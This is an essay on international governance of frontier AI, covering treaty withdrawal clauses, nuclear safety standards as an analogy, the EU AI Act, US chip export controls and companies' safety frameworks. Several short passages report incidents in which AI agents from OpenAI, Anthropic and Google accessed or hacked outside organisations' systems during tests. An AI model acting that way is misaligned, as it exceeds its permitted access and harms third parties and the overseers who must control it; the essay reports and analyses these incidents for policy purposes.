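A state that can neither block a change nor opt out of it may still be able to leave the treaty. Under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each party has the right, "in exercising its national sovereignty", to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, and describe the events. Others may dispute its reasons, but the clause leaves the decision to the withdrawing state.

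North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, after the IAEA demanded to inspect two sites it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. During talks with the United States that June, North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the withdrawal and claimed that it needed to wait only one more day. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

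Many governments do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal, and the United States considers the country to be in violation of the treaty, according to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. This has not stopped North Korea from building weapons. The notice period gave diplomats time to negotiate in 1993 but was almost useless ten years later. Drafters of an AI treaty could prevent this from happening again by requiring any state that suspends its notice to restart the full notice period.

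### Finke's fixed first period

Finke surveyed the exit terms of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and ozone. None of these treaties sets conditions for ending the whole treaty because it has achieved its purpose. The exit terms mainly cover a state that wants to leave before then. He therefore considers how states could decide when to relax a limit on AI.

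Finke ranks four aims for such a decision. The most important is accuracy, meaning that states should relax the limit only when they have dealt with the danger. Preserving sovereignty comes second, ahead of ease of verification and a record of success in earlier treaties. He expects governments to change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, and he thinks a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty.

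Finke recommends a first period of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of that period, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave at any time because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

He bases the four months on how fast a rival could build a data centre. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and is starting to build. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so the members would have just enough time to leave and stay ahead. This notice period is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

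The proposal assumes that the agreement limits training computation and that China and all NATO members sign it. It also assumes that some countries outside the agreement could still develop frontier AI. If none could, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Finally, it assumes that members cannot remotely halt each other's AI development or reliably foresee a build-up elsewhere, and that governments consider AI about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s. Trump's government plainly does not, though Finke replies that governments willing to negotiate such an agreement probably would.

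The notice period works less well if a member leaves to race. B could prepare in secret, give notice and start a forbidden training run four months later. A would probably have time to restart its own frontier work, but both would then be racing. A longer notice period would protect A better against B, but A would also have to wait longer before it could leave to respond to an outsider. Members could accept the longer period if inspectors tracked chips well enough to detect a build-up early, wherever it happened.

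### Whether easy exit brings states in

Suppose states A and B have a 30% chance of signing a permanent treaty, with no right to leave, and a 60% chance of signing one with a withdrawal clause. The treaty would hold the total yearly risk at 1 in 10,000, while a race would raise it to 4 in 10,000. If nobody broke the permanent treaty, the average risk from proposing it would be 3.1 in 10,000. With the withdrawal clause, the average would be 2.2 in 10,000 if nobody left, and 3.1 in 10,000 if the treaty lasted only half the period. A clause that doubles the chance of signature is therefore worth having as long as the treaty lasts more than half the period.

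Most treaties survive even though their members may leave. Finke finds that only North Korea has used Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that no state has left the Biological Weapons Convention or the Montreal Protocol. But each of these treaties has nearly 190 members or more, and most of those members had little wish to do what the treaties forbid. An agreement on frontier AI would fail if either A or B left, so treaties between two rivals are a better comparison. The United States withdrew in 2002 from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, and in 2019 from their 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. Both treaties ended, but each had lasted about thirty years, so the right to leave had not made them worthless. AI could give one side a reason to leave much sooner, because a lead of a few months may matter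 more than it did with missiles.

A treaty without a withdrawal clause would still not fully bind states. Under the general law of treaties, a state can in rare cases withdraw because circumstances have fundamentally changed, and Finke thinks a breakthrough by an outsider might qualify. A state that believed its survival was at stake might also break the treaty, and the other members would then get no notice.

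Drafters could instead rule out withdrawal for a limited time. Under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the size of warships and their guns, no party could leave before the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in 1934, and a naval race followed soon after the treaty expired. The main limits lasted about fourteen years, although some parties built ships larger than the treaty allowed.

No government is likely to accept a frontier AI agreement that it cannot leave for fourteen years, particularly if others could tighten the limit in that time. But a state that can leave on four months' notice has little to fear from a majority, because it can leave if the majority tightens the limit more than it will tolerate. Negotiators could therefore offer A and B a first period of two or three years in which neither could leave and any change needed the consent of both. After that, a majority could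 tighten the limit, and any state that disagreed could leave.

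## Whether voluntary standards can do the work of a binding limit

Many governments that would refuse a binding limit would accept common standards if each state could choose whether to adopt them. Under this compromise, experts from many countries would agree on how to test frontier models and how much risk to allow, and each government would write as much of this into its own law as it wished. No state would be bound by a vote it had lost or inspected without its consent. However, the states and companies with the most dangerous models might be the ones to ignore the standards.

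Nuclear safety is a good test of the compromise. A reactor accident can contaminate other countries, as Chernobyl did in 1986, yet states have kept most decisions about reactor safety for themselves. The IAEA's accident-prevention work is separate from its weapons inspections, and states are much freer to ignore the accident-prevention work.

### Whom the IAEA's safety standards bind

The IAEA has published more than 200 safety standards, according to *The IAEA's International Safety Standards* by ONR, the British nuclear regulator. Agency staff and consultants draft each standard, expert committees review it, and governments comment on it. Every member state may nominate experts to the committees. A commission that includes senior national officials then endorses the text, and the IAEA's board must also approve the more important standards.

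The standards bind the agency in its own operations and bind states only in projects the agency assists. A state that wants help with a reactor must first sign an agreement to apply them to it. Outside those projects, governments may adopt, change or ignore the standards.

Most governments use the IAEA's safety standards although they are voluntary. In the foreword to the agency's *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2024), Rafael Grossi calls the standards an "indispensable reference point" for the vast majority of members. He heads the agency and so has an interest in this claim, but it is plausible. A small country saves years of work by copying rules that experts have already tested, and shared rules make nuclear equipment easier to trade. Even Britain, which has long experience with reactors, has used the standards as a benchmark when reviewing its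 own safety principles.

Adopting the IAEA's standards is cheap for a country that has yet to build its reactors but can be very expensive for one whose reactors date from the 1970s. The IAEA lets each state decide how to apply the standards to older plants. Governments must also decide for themselves how to balance the benefits of nuclear power against the risks. The standards therefore make national methods more alike but leave the tolerable level of risk largely to each state.

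### A target without legal force

In *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999), the IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group did propose a numerical target for severe core damage, meaning serious damage to the fuel inside a reactor. Such damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation at an existing plant, and no more than once in 100,000 years at a future one. The group thought good emergency measures could make large releases of radioactivity at least ten times rarer than core damage.

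These figures have little official standing. The agency did not ask member states to comment on the draft, its board did not adopt the report, and the foreword makes clear that it is not a safety standard. Yet South Korea uses the same figure of 1 in 10,000 for core damage. For large releases, Canada uses 1 in a million a year and Finland 1 in 2 million. Governments can evidently adopt a number that has no legal force, though they may choose different ones.

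The target applies to each reactor, so it does not limit the world's total risk. If all 438 reactors that existed in early 2015 had exactly met the target of 1 in 10,000 a year, the world could have expected severe core damage about once every 23 years. Building another 438 such reactors would have doubled the risk without any plant missing the target. A voluntary standard for each AI laboratory would have the same weakness.

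Engineers can at least estimate whether a reactor meets the target. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method for doing this to an American study of 1975. Analysts start with a disaster, work out which combinations of failures could cause it, and estimate the probability of each. If a plant loses outside power once in 100 years and its backup generators fail one time in 100, it will lose all power about once in 10,000 years. But this holds only if the two failures are independent. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power and caused a tsunami that flooded most of the generators.

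The operating record is a rougher check. By early 2015 the world's power reactors had run for a combined 15,000 years or so, and three accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) had each severely damaged at least one core. That is about 2 accidents per 10,000 years of operation, twice the target for existing plants. Three accidents are too few for a precise estimate, and two of them happened before the group published any target.

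### How the Convention on Nuclear Safety works

After Chernobyl, governments also wanted a treaty. In 1994 they adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the first legally binding treaty on the safety of nuclear installations. By 2015 it had 77 parties, including every country with nuclear power plants except Iran. In its preamble, the parties reaffirm that responsibility for safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over a plant (Euratom, *Convention on nuclear safety*, 1999).

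The convention's duties are binding but general. A state must have a regulator that is separate from the promoters of nuclear energy, choose sites carefully and prepare for emergencies. Article 6 requires it to make all reasonably practicable improvements to existing plants where necessary, and to plan to close those it cannot upgrade. But each government decides what is practicable, and the convention contains no target for core damage.

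Parties check on each other through peer review. Every three years each government reports on how it manages safety, and the others criticise the report at a meeting. If many of them raise the same concern, the government knows it may need to change something. In 1995 President Bill Clinton told the Senate he hoped that having to demonstrate compliance in front of other countries would encourage governments to improve (U.S. Congress, 1995). But nobody can order a state to act, and because the discussions are confidential, voters cannot easily use them to pressure their own government.

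Japan's experience shows how this can fail. In 2010, the Japanese government reported that it had ensured implementation of the convention. The Fukushima accident happened the next year. *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs 2015) concludes that Japan had apparently not upheld the convention's standards on licensing, rulemaking and oversight, especially those requiring an independent regulator and safe sites. These duties were binding, so the problem was partly that nobody could enforce them.

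### Switzerland's attempt to make the standard stricter

Soon after Fukushima, Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's standards and peer reviews compulsory. China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty, according to Hibbs.

In December 2013, Switzerland proposed a narrower change, which would have added a design objective to Article 18 of the convention. Plants should be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened anyway, to avoid releases that caused long-term contamination outside the site. States would also have to apply this objective to existing plants to identify and carry out "appropriate safety improvements". The amendment did not specify a probability or particular equipment.

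In April 2014 two thirds of the parties voting agreed to hold a conference on the proposed amendment. Dahl's *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* reported that by that autumn the United States was lobbying against it, and Russia and Canada had signalled opposition. An American official compared it to trying to "drop a Ferrari engine into a Volkswagen". The United States generated more nuclear power than any other country, and Russia exported the most reactors. They resisted the amendment together although their relations were at their worst since the Cold War, as Swissinfo reported. Similarly, the United States and China could be rivals in frontier AI and still agree that outsiders should not limit it.

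A European diplomat told Dahl that opponents saw the matter as one of "national sovereignty". They also feared that owners would have to close old reactors because upgrades would be too expensive or technically impossible. *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015) reports that some said ratification would take years and distract from practical work, or that stricter rules would put off countries already reluctant to submit fully to peer review.

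Cost probably mattered a good deal. Many governments did not object in principle to the amendment's implications for new reactors, and the dispute was mainly about old ones. A government that objected only to outside rules should have minded both equally. Commercial rivalry may also have mattered. Hibbs notes that French and Russian reactors had a "core catcher" outside the reactor vessel to hold melted fuel, while an American design kept the fuel inside the vessel. Manufacturers did not want a treaty that favoured a competitor's design.

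The concern about ratification was reasonable. An amendment needed approval by three quarters of the parties to enter into force, and would have bound only those that accepted it. An amendment to another nuclear treaty, on protecting nuclear material from theft, was adopted in 2005 and did not take effect until 2016.

Switzerland gave up its nuclear safety amendment without forcing a vote. Countries that had no nuclear plants or already had similar rules would have supported it, according to the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI in *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. But the United States, China and India would not have, so the new rule would not have covered many of the world's reactors. Winning the vote would have required little of the countries that supported the amendment and changed little at the plants that worried them most. A frontier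 AI treaty that bound only the states that joined it would have the same defect.

### What the Vienna Declaration changed

On 9 February 2015 the parties unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) lists the declaration's three principles. New plants should prevent accidents and avoid radioactive releases that are early or large enough to require long-term protective measures. Existing plants should have regular safety assessments, and owners should make timely improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". National rules should take the IAEA's standards into account.

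The declaration created no new legal duty, and the parties agreed to use its principles as a guide only "as appropriate". But they decided to report on how they applied the principles, including their planned improvements to existing plants, and to examine each other's technical criteria at the next review meeting.

Supporters of the amendment disagreed about the result. Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss regulator, called it a success and said parts of it were more specific than his country's proposal. France's regulator considered it a setback because it did not strengthen states' legal obligations. Berdennikov (2015), in *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov, head of the Russian delegation*, welcomed the consensus because a split between the parties would have put the convention at risk. Grossi, who presided over the conference as Argentina's ambassador, also wanted to avoid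 two sets of rules. The declaration's one clear advantage was that it took effect immediately and covered the American, Russian and Chinese reactors.

### The binding European rule

The European Union had already made a similar objective binding on its members through a directive in July 2014. National law must require new plants to be designed with the aim of avoiding early or large radioactive releases. Regulators must use the same aim as a reference when they require reasonably practicable improvements at older plants. The duty to improve older plants is therefore about as flexible as the one in Vienna. But the EU can enforce its duty, because the European Commission can take a non-compliant government to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine it for ignoring a judgment.

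It is hard to tell how much this has changed conduct. French utilities were spending about four times as much on safety upgrades as American ones, according to industry estimates in Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*. But the directive was then only seven months old, so it can explain little of the difference. European regulators had required continual upgrades for years, and companies could afford them because electricity markets were heavily regulated. In the United States, where power companies faced more competition, regulators and industry preferred cheaper measures that they considered effective.

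The EU may thus have bound its members to something that many of them were already doing. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised this objection to easy treaties. A binding rule can still be useful, because it makes relaxing standards harder for a later government when money is short. EU members also share a court and a long habit of making law together, unlike the United States and China.

### Whether peer review made reactors safer

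There is little evidence that peer review itself changed practice. Hibbs thinks the convention may have raised governments' aspirations and contributed to higher standards, but that its success "can't really be quantified". The reviews are also confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check whether a country acted on a criticism.

In 2007 a separate IAEA review mission advised Japan to clarify the role of its nuclear regulator, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan created an independent regulator only in 2012, after the Fukushima accident. The outside reviewers could identify part of the problem but could not get the government to fix it in time.

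Practice did change after Fukushima. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said in 2014 that he had seen concrete safety improvements at every nuclear plant he had visited since the accident. Nearly all the parties that operated plants had reassessed, or promised to reassess, whether their reactors could withstand extreme events, and critics of the Swiss amendment pointed out that American industry had spent billions of dollars on safety. This is good evidence that states and companies can act without a new treaty. But the accident is more likely than peer review to have caused these changes. A system that improves mainly after disasters would be a poor way to manage the risk of an AI event that kills a million people.

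Nuclear operators also have their own strong reasons to avoid accidents. A meltdown destroys an expensive plant, and as the IAEA's former head Mohamed ElBaradei wrote, a serious accident anywhere affects public opinion of nuclear power everywhere. Germany decided to close its reactors after an accident in Japan. AI companies would suffer from a disaster too, but they may gain much more from being a few months ahead of a rival than a power company gains from opening a reactor early. Voluntary standards in AI would therefore have to counter a stronger temptation to rush.

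### The Seoul plan for thresholds

In a statement at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 states and the EU said they planned to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless mitigated. They wanted to develop proposals with companies and researchers before the next summit. The United States signed the statement, but China did not. Separately, 16 AI companies promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

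The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, also covered jobs, energy and access to AI. Its final statement contained no thresholds for severe risk, and the United States and Britain did not sign it. At the Delhi summit a year later, Kratsios made his case for local rules instead. By December 2026 the states that had met in Seoul had still not agreed on a single threshold.

This is partly because Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit. A treaty might have lasted longer, though he has left treaties too. In 2024, Belfield expected that the summits and national AI safety institutes could develop step by step into an international agency, with each step creating pressure to close loopholes. Two years later, the signatories of the Norwegian and Finnish Call were still only asking states to explore creating such an agency.

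The companies did more than the governments. Several published frameworks with capability thresholds that should trigger stronger security or a pause in deployment. But Jackson and colleagues find that most of these thresholds are qualitative. For example, a company may promise to act if its model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon, but not say how much help is meaningful, so two companies could adopt the same wording and accept very different risks.

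The numbers are missing partly for scientific reasons. Analysts can list most of the ways a reactor's pumps and valves might fail, but a general-purpose model can fail or help an attacker in ways nobody has listed. Tests of a model's abilities also do not show how likely an attack is, because that depends on who wants to attack and how well the targets defend themselves. Jackson and colleagues describe methods for estimating each step from a model's ability to the final harm, but say researchers do not yet agree on the best one. States could therefore agree on how to report tests long before they could agree on a target like the one for reactor core damage.

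Some governments have made parts of the voluntary approach compulsory. A California law requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that their models contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess systemic risks, and its accompanying code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. Neither law sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. As with reactors, governments have found it easier to require an assessment than to agree on what result would be too dangerous.

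### The White House accord

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 is narrower than the Seoul plan, but it gives its six companies firm dates for hiring external auditors and setting minimum internal controls. As of early December neither deadline had passed, so nobody could yet tell how much the companies would change.

An audit could improve on peer review between governments, because auditors can examine a company's records and staff instead of relying on a national report. If a company promises two independent checks before it gives an AI agent access to the internet, an auditor can find out whether it made them. But the auditor cannot say whether the remaining risk is tolerable unless somebody has decided how much risk to tolerate. If each company decides that for itself, companies could all pass good audits while posing different levels of risk.

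The accord also does not bind laboratories in China or new companies elsewhere, so American companies that slow down under it get no promise of restraint in return.

### What would show that voluntary standards suffice

Voluntary standards could greatly reduce risk and still fail to meet a global limit. Suppose the limit is a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 of an event that kills a million people, and ten laboratories each run a risk of 1 in 1,000, for a total of about 100 in 10,000. They would meet the limit if all ten followed a voluntary standard of 1 in 100,000 each. If nine comply and one stays at 1 in 1,000, the total falls to 10.9 in 10,000. That is 89% lower than before but almost eleven times the limit, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from one laboratory.

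Counting signatures would therefore be misleading. Adoption by the laboratories for which compliance was most expensive would matter more. In nuclear safety, that would have meant owners of old American reactors accepting the Swiss objective. In AI, it would mean a leading company delaying a profitable model because it had failed a common test, while a rival released its own.

Companies would also have to disclose their failures, including those outsiders would otherwise miss. Auditors could check this by searching a sample of records. If they found 20 serious failures and the company had reported only 5 of them, its public record would be a poor guide to its safety. Japan's 2010 report shows why a government's or company's own assurance of compliance is not enough.

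Finally, the standard would have to change how laboratories behave. Researchers could compare how often laboratories stopped dangerous work before and after adopting it, and check whether they fixed problems that reviewers found without waiting for an accident to force them. Governments could agree on these measures now and set a date, perhaps two years away, for judging the results. A binding limit would add less if the most dangerous laboratories had complied by then, but if they had not, objectors could no longer present voluntary standards as equally safe.

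## Whether refusing a treaty keeps the choice national

Governments that reject a global risk limit generally assume that each state will otherwise decide for itself how much risk to accept. Critics answer that a few governments and companies already decide for everyone. If Kenya stayed out of every AI treaty, its government still could not control how dangerous a model OpenAI trains, which safeguards a Chinese laboratory uses, or when either releases its models.

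Outsiders can influence a country's AI risk in three main ways. Governments of large markets can make developers follow their rules, supplier states can decide who gets chips and models, and developers decide when a model is safe enough to release. Some of these decisions limit how much risk the world faces, while others mainly determine which countries have the most capable AI.

### What the EU asks of developers

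The EU's AI Act applies to any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. The Act does not cover military AI. A company whose model poses a systemic risk must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said they expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have these duties.

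Under the Code, each company that signs must define measurable risk tiers based on what its model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something. It may develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. If not, it must add safeguards or withhold the model, then assess the risk again.

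The EU requires companies to set a tolerable level of risk but lets them choose it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies must at least fix their criteria beforehand, so they cannot relax them just as they are deciding whether to release a model. A company can still revise its criteria between models, but it must record what it changed and why.

The European Commission can overrule a company's choice for the European market. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models by demanding information, testing models itself, imposing fines and, in serious cases, restricting or withdrawing a model. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information later that month.

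In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Some lawyers think the EU's AI Act does not cover these incidents because it exempts research and testing. A Commission official replied that the rules do not cover testing but apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Even if the courts agree with the official, the EU could act only after an escape and could not set a limit beforehand on a laboratory's risk of one.

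### Whether European rules spread to other countries

European rules sometimes protect people outside Europe. After the EU required a common charging port for phones, Apple put that port on the iPhones it sold everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect", and her 2020 book sets out five conditions for it. Frontier AI meets some of them better than others.

One condition is a market that companies do not want to lose. The EU largely meets it, with about 450 million mostly prosperous consumers. But in 2024 Meta withheld some models from Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation, so developers can do without European customers for a while.

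The EU must also be able to enforce its rules. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and thought it would have to pay much more to attract skilled staff. More than a year later, the AI researcher Harshvardhan Pandit said that the office still needed many more people and more technical expertise, according to ZDFheute's *KI-Modelle außer Kontrolle?*.

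The rules have to be strict as well, and the EU's are strict mainly about how companies assess risk. If other countries benefit from the EU's Code of Practice, they will mostly get better tests and records. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the Code would probably make frontier companies' practices safer, which could happen even if every company chose a different level of risk.

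Bradford's fourth condition is that companies cannot escape the rules by moving. European consumers stay where they are, so a company that wants to sell to them must comply even if its head office is in California. But it can train and test its models outside Europe, and a model it uses only internally may never reach the European market.

The last condition is that making a separate European product costs more than following European rules everywhere. Suppose, for illustration, that a company earns $20 billion a year in Europe and would spend $6 billion to train its next model safely enough for European rules. If a second model just for Europe would cost $7 billion, the company would make the safer model for everyone. If a $500 million filter for European users satisfied the rules, the company would install the filter and leave the model unchanged elsewhere. If compliance delayed the model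 by six months and cost $30 billion in worldwide sales, the company would leave Europe. This example suggests that market access works best for moderately expensive safety measures that developers must build into the model itself, and poorly for a halt or a long delay, which a strict global limit might require.

The EU's fines may also be too small to deter companies from breaking the rules. Under the AI Act, fines for these companies cannot exceed €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, the maximum would have been just under €400 million on its 2025 revenue, according to ZDFheute. Such a fine alone would do little to deter a company that could save $6 billion by ignoring the rules. The threat of losing the whole European market might deter it, but ZDFheute reports that Brussels is not considering bans. An EU official also told AFP that the EU's dependence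 on the United States affects enforcement.

Smaller affected states can benefit from European rules without negotiating anything, but they have no say in them. They could copy the EU AI Act. The AI Office could help by sharing what it learns from companies' risk reports, as the Code of Practice's drafters urged, though it would have to protect trade secrets.

### From the diffusion rule to the chip rule of November 2026

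The United States influences other countries more directly, because its export controls cover most of the advanced chips used to train AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies would have had largely free access to chips, most other countries would have faced limits, and China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes would have remained largely cut off. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the first group, so Poland would have faced limits that Germany did not, although both belong to the EU's single market.

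The diffusion rule also created the first export control on the weights of advanced models, the trained numbers that determine how a model behaves. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) notes that officials would have presumed refusal for most destinations. This control could have reduced the risk of dangerous models spreading, but it would not have limited what American companies trained at home.

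The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Its replacement dropped the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The United States had proposed and abandoned worldwide controls within two years, and other countries could only lobby against them or adapt.

The new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, addresses companies that rent computing power from abroad. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other restricted countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations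 a second, 750 of them could carry out about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, just below the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. A Chinese company could therefore rent only modest training capacity at one site before exporters needed an American licence to supply it with chips.

The control also applies to chips already installed abroad. A data centre in Thailand may need American permission to use its own machines for a large Chinese customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to a company headquartered in the United States. Exports to about 40 other countries already required licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The United States may restrict imports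 from countries that tolerate evasion. It could defend these controls under the WTO's security exceptions, and the WTO has no working Appellate Body to overrule it.

Chip controls do not set a tolerable level of catastrophic risk, and they may not reduce total risk. Suppose state A's laboratories run a yearly risk of 50 in a million, and state B's do the same amount of work at 100 in a million. If A's chip controls halve B's work and A's laboratories take over that work, the total falls from 150 to 125 in a million. If the two states' risk levels were swapped, the total would rise from 150 to 175. Affected states have no vote on this shift and may not know which country's laboratories are safer.

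Governments can seek licences, offer concessions or buy weaker chips from China. Malaysia chose to cooperate in part. Its trade minister said, days before Washington released the new rule, that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Governments can also try to build their own systems. By January 2026 more than 50 countries had nearly 130 national programmes to develop AI without foreign control, according to a count that Kurosaki cites. Such programmes might make a country less dependent on the United States, but they would not make American laboratories safer.

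### The order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic could not easily sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that American officials were apparently worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

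The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. One government had decided that a model was too dangerous for nearly everyone on Earth, then decided 18 days later that it was safe enough, and no other government had a vote. ZDFheute reports that a temporary American export stop, probably this one, contributed to a months-long delay before the EU's cybersecurity agency could test models itself. An EU official admitted that this could happen again.

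This is the best evidence that a developer state can set the level of risk for others. But the United States only restricted who could use the two models. It did not require Anthropic to delete them or stop training more capable ones, so the order could have reduced the danger of misuse by customers but not the danger of a model escaping from a laboratory.

### Pax Silica and pressure to choose sides

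The United States also offers countries reasons to adopt American AI. In February 2026 it announced new financing for buyers, a fund at the World Bank and a plan to include partner countries' leading AI companies in American export packages. Kratsios told governments to aim for strategic autonomy instead of full self-sufficiency, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Buyers can also keep sensitive data within their borders.

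Pax Silica, the American effort to secure supply chains for AI and chips, began with seven signatories in December 2025 and had 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). About 35 countries, many of them also in Pax Silica, signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity, in which they promise to favour growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau dismissed "the myth of AI global governance" at the summit where the United States presented the declaration.

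The American position here is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's view that AI rules must be local. A government that finds strict limits best for its people could still adopt them, since the declaration appears to be a political promise and not a treaty. But it would be at odds with the country that supplies its chips and models. The United States therefore makes it harder for other countries to choose a stricter level of risk, though it does not set the level for them.

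The Irish Times reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused those who organise exclusive technology groups of "forcing countries to pick sides" and helping a few powers pursue "digital hegemony". His complaint has some basis, because a country that needs American licences has reason to avoid Chinese customers. China also has an interest in making the complaint, because it sells AI systems and has proposed its own international AI organisation.

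Many countries have so far avoided fully choosing a side. India joined Pax Silica in February and voted for Russia's UN resolution in November. The EU joined in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026) but still enforces the AI Act against American companies. Singapore, a founding signatory, also signed the Norwegian and Finnish Call and proposed a UN convention. Joining Pax Silica did not exempt Singapore from the new chip licences, so choosing the American side does not guarantee access to American chips.

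Countries with something that others need can bargain. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the machines required for the most advanced chips. But the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe weakens its own position because it has no cohesive policy for its chip industry. Even a government in a strong position would probably use some of its bargaining power to secure chips, leaving less for obtaining safer models.

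### When companies choose the level

In practice, a frontier company usually makes the first decision about whether its model is safe enough. It normally chooses the capability thresholds in its safety framework, runs most of the tests and judges the results. Sample wording in a template from METR, a research group that tests frontier models, describes a level of risk as unacceptable "without adequate safety and security measures". A company that reached this level could therefore continue if it considered its safeguards adequate.

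These frameworks can limit risk, unlike chip controls, which mostly move capability from one country to another. A company that delays a model until it has fixed a dangerous flaw protects people in every country where the model could have done harm. But it may be less willing to wait if a competitor does not. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to do this only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, but it would have judged that itself.

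A release decision also comes too late for some dangers. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports Google's disclosure in September 2026 that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported similar incidents.

Most affected states have no formal part in these decisions. The Code of Practice requires a company to describe whether and how input from governments influences its choice to proceed, but the company could truthfully answer that the input has no influence. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Commission could enforce that view in Europe, but Kenya could probably do little more than ask a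 company not to release such a system.

### Whether market pressure is easier to escape than a treaty

Defenders of national choice can answer that this pressure is still better than a treaty. Governments can reject an American offer, bargain over a licence or wait for a new president. Companies can decline to sign the European Code, as Meta did in 2025, though they must then find another way to comply with the Act. By contrast, a state that has ratified a treaty setting a global risk limit may have to wait years to leave, and its courts may enforce the limit in the meantime.

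Events in 2025 and 2026 support part of this answer. The diffusion rule never took effect in practice, and the order against Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks. The United Arab Emirates now needs licences for advanced chips, except for transactions between preapproved entities. Treaties rarely change this quickly or allow such individual arrangements.

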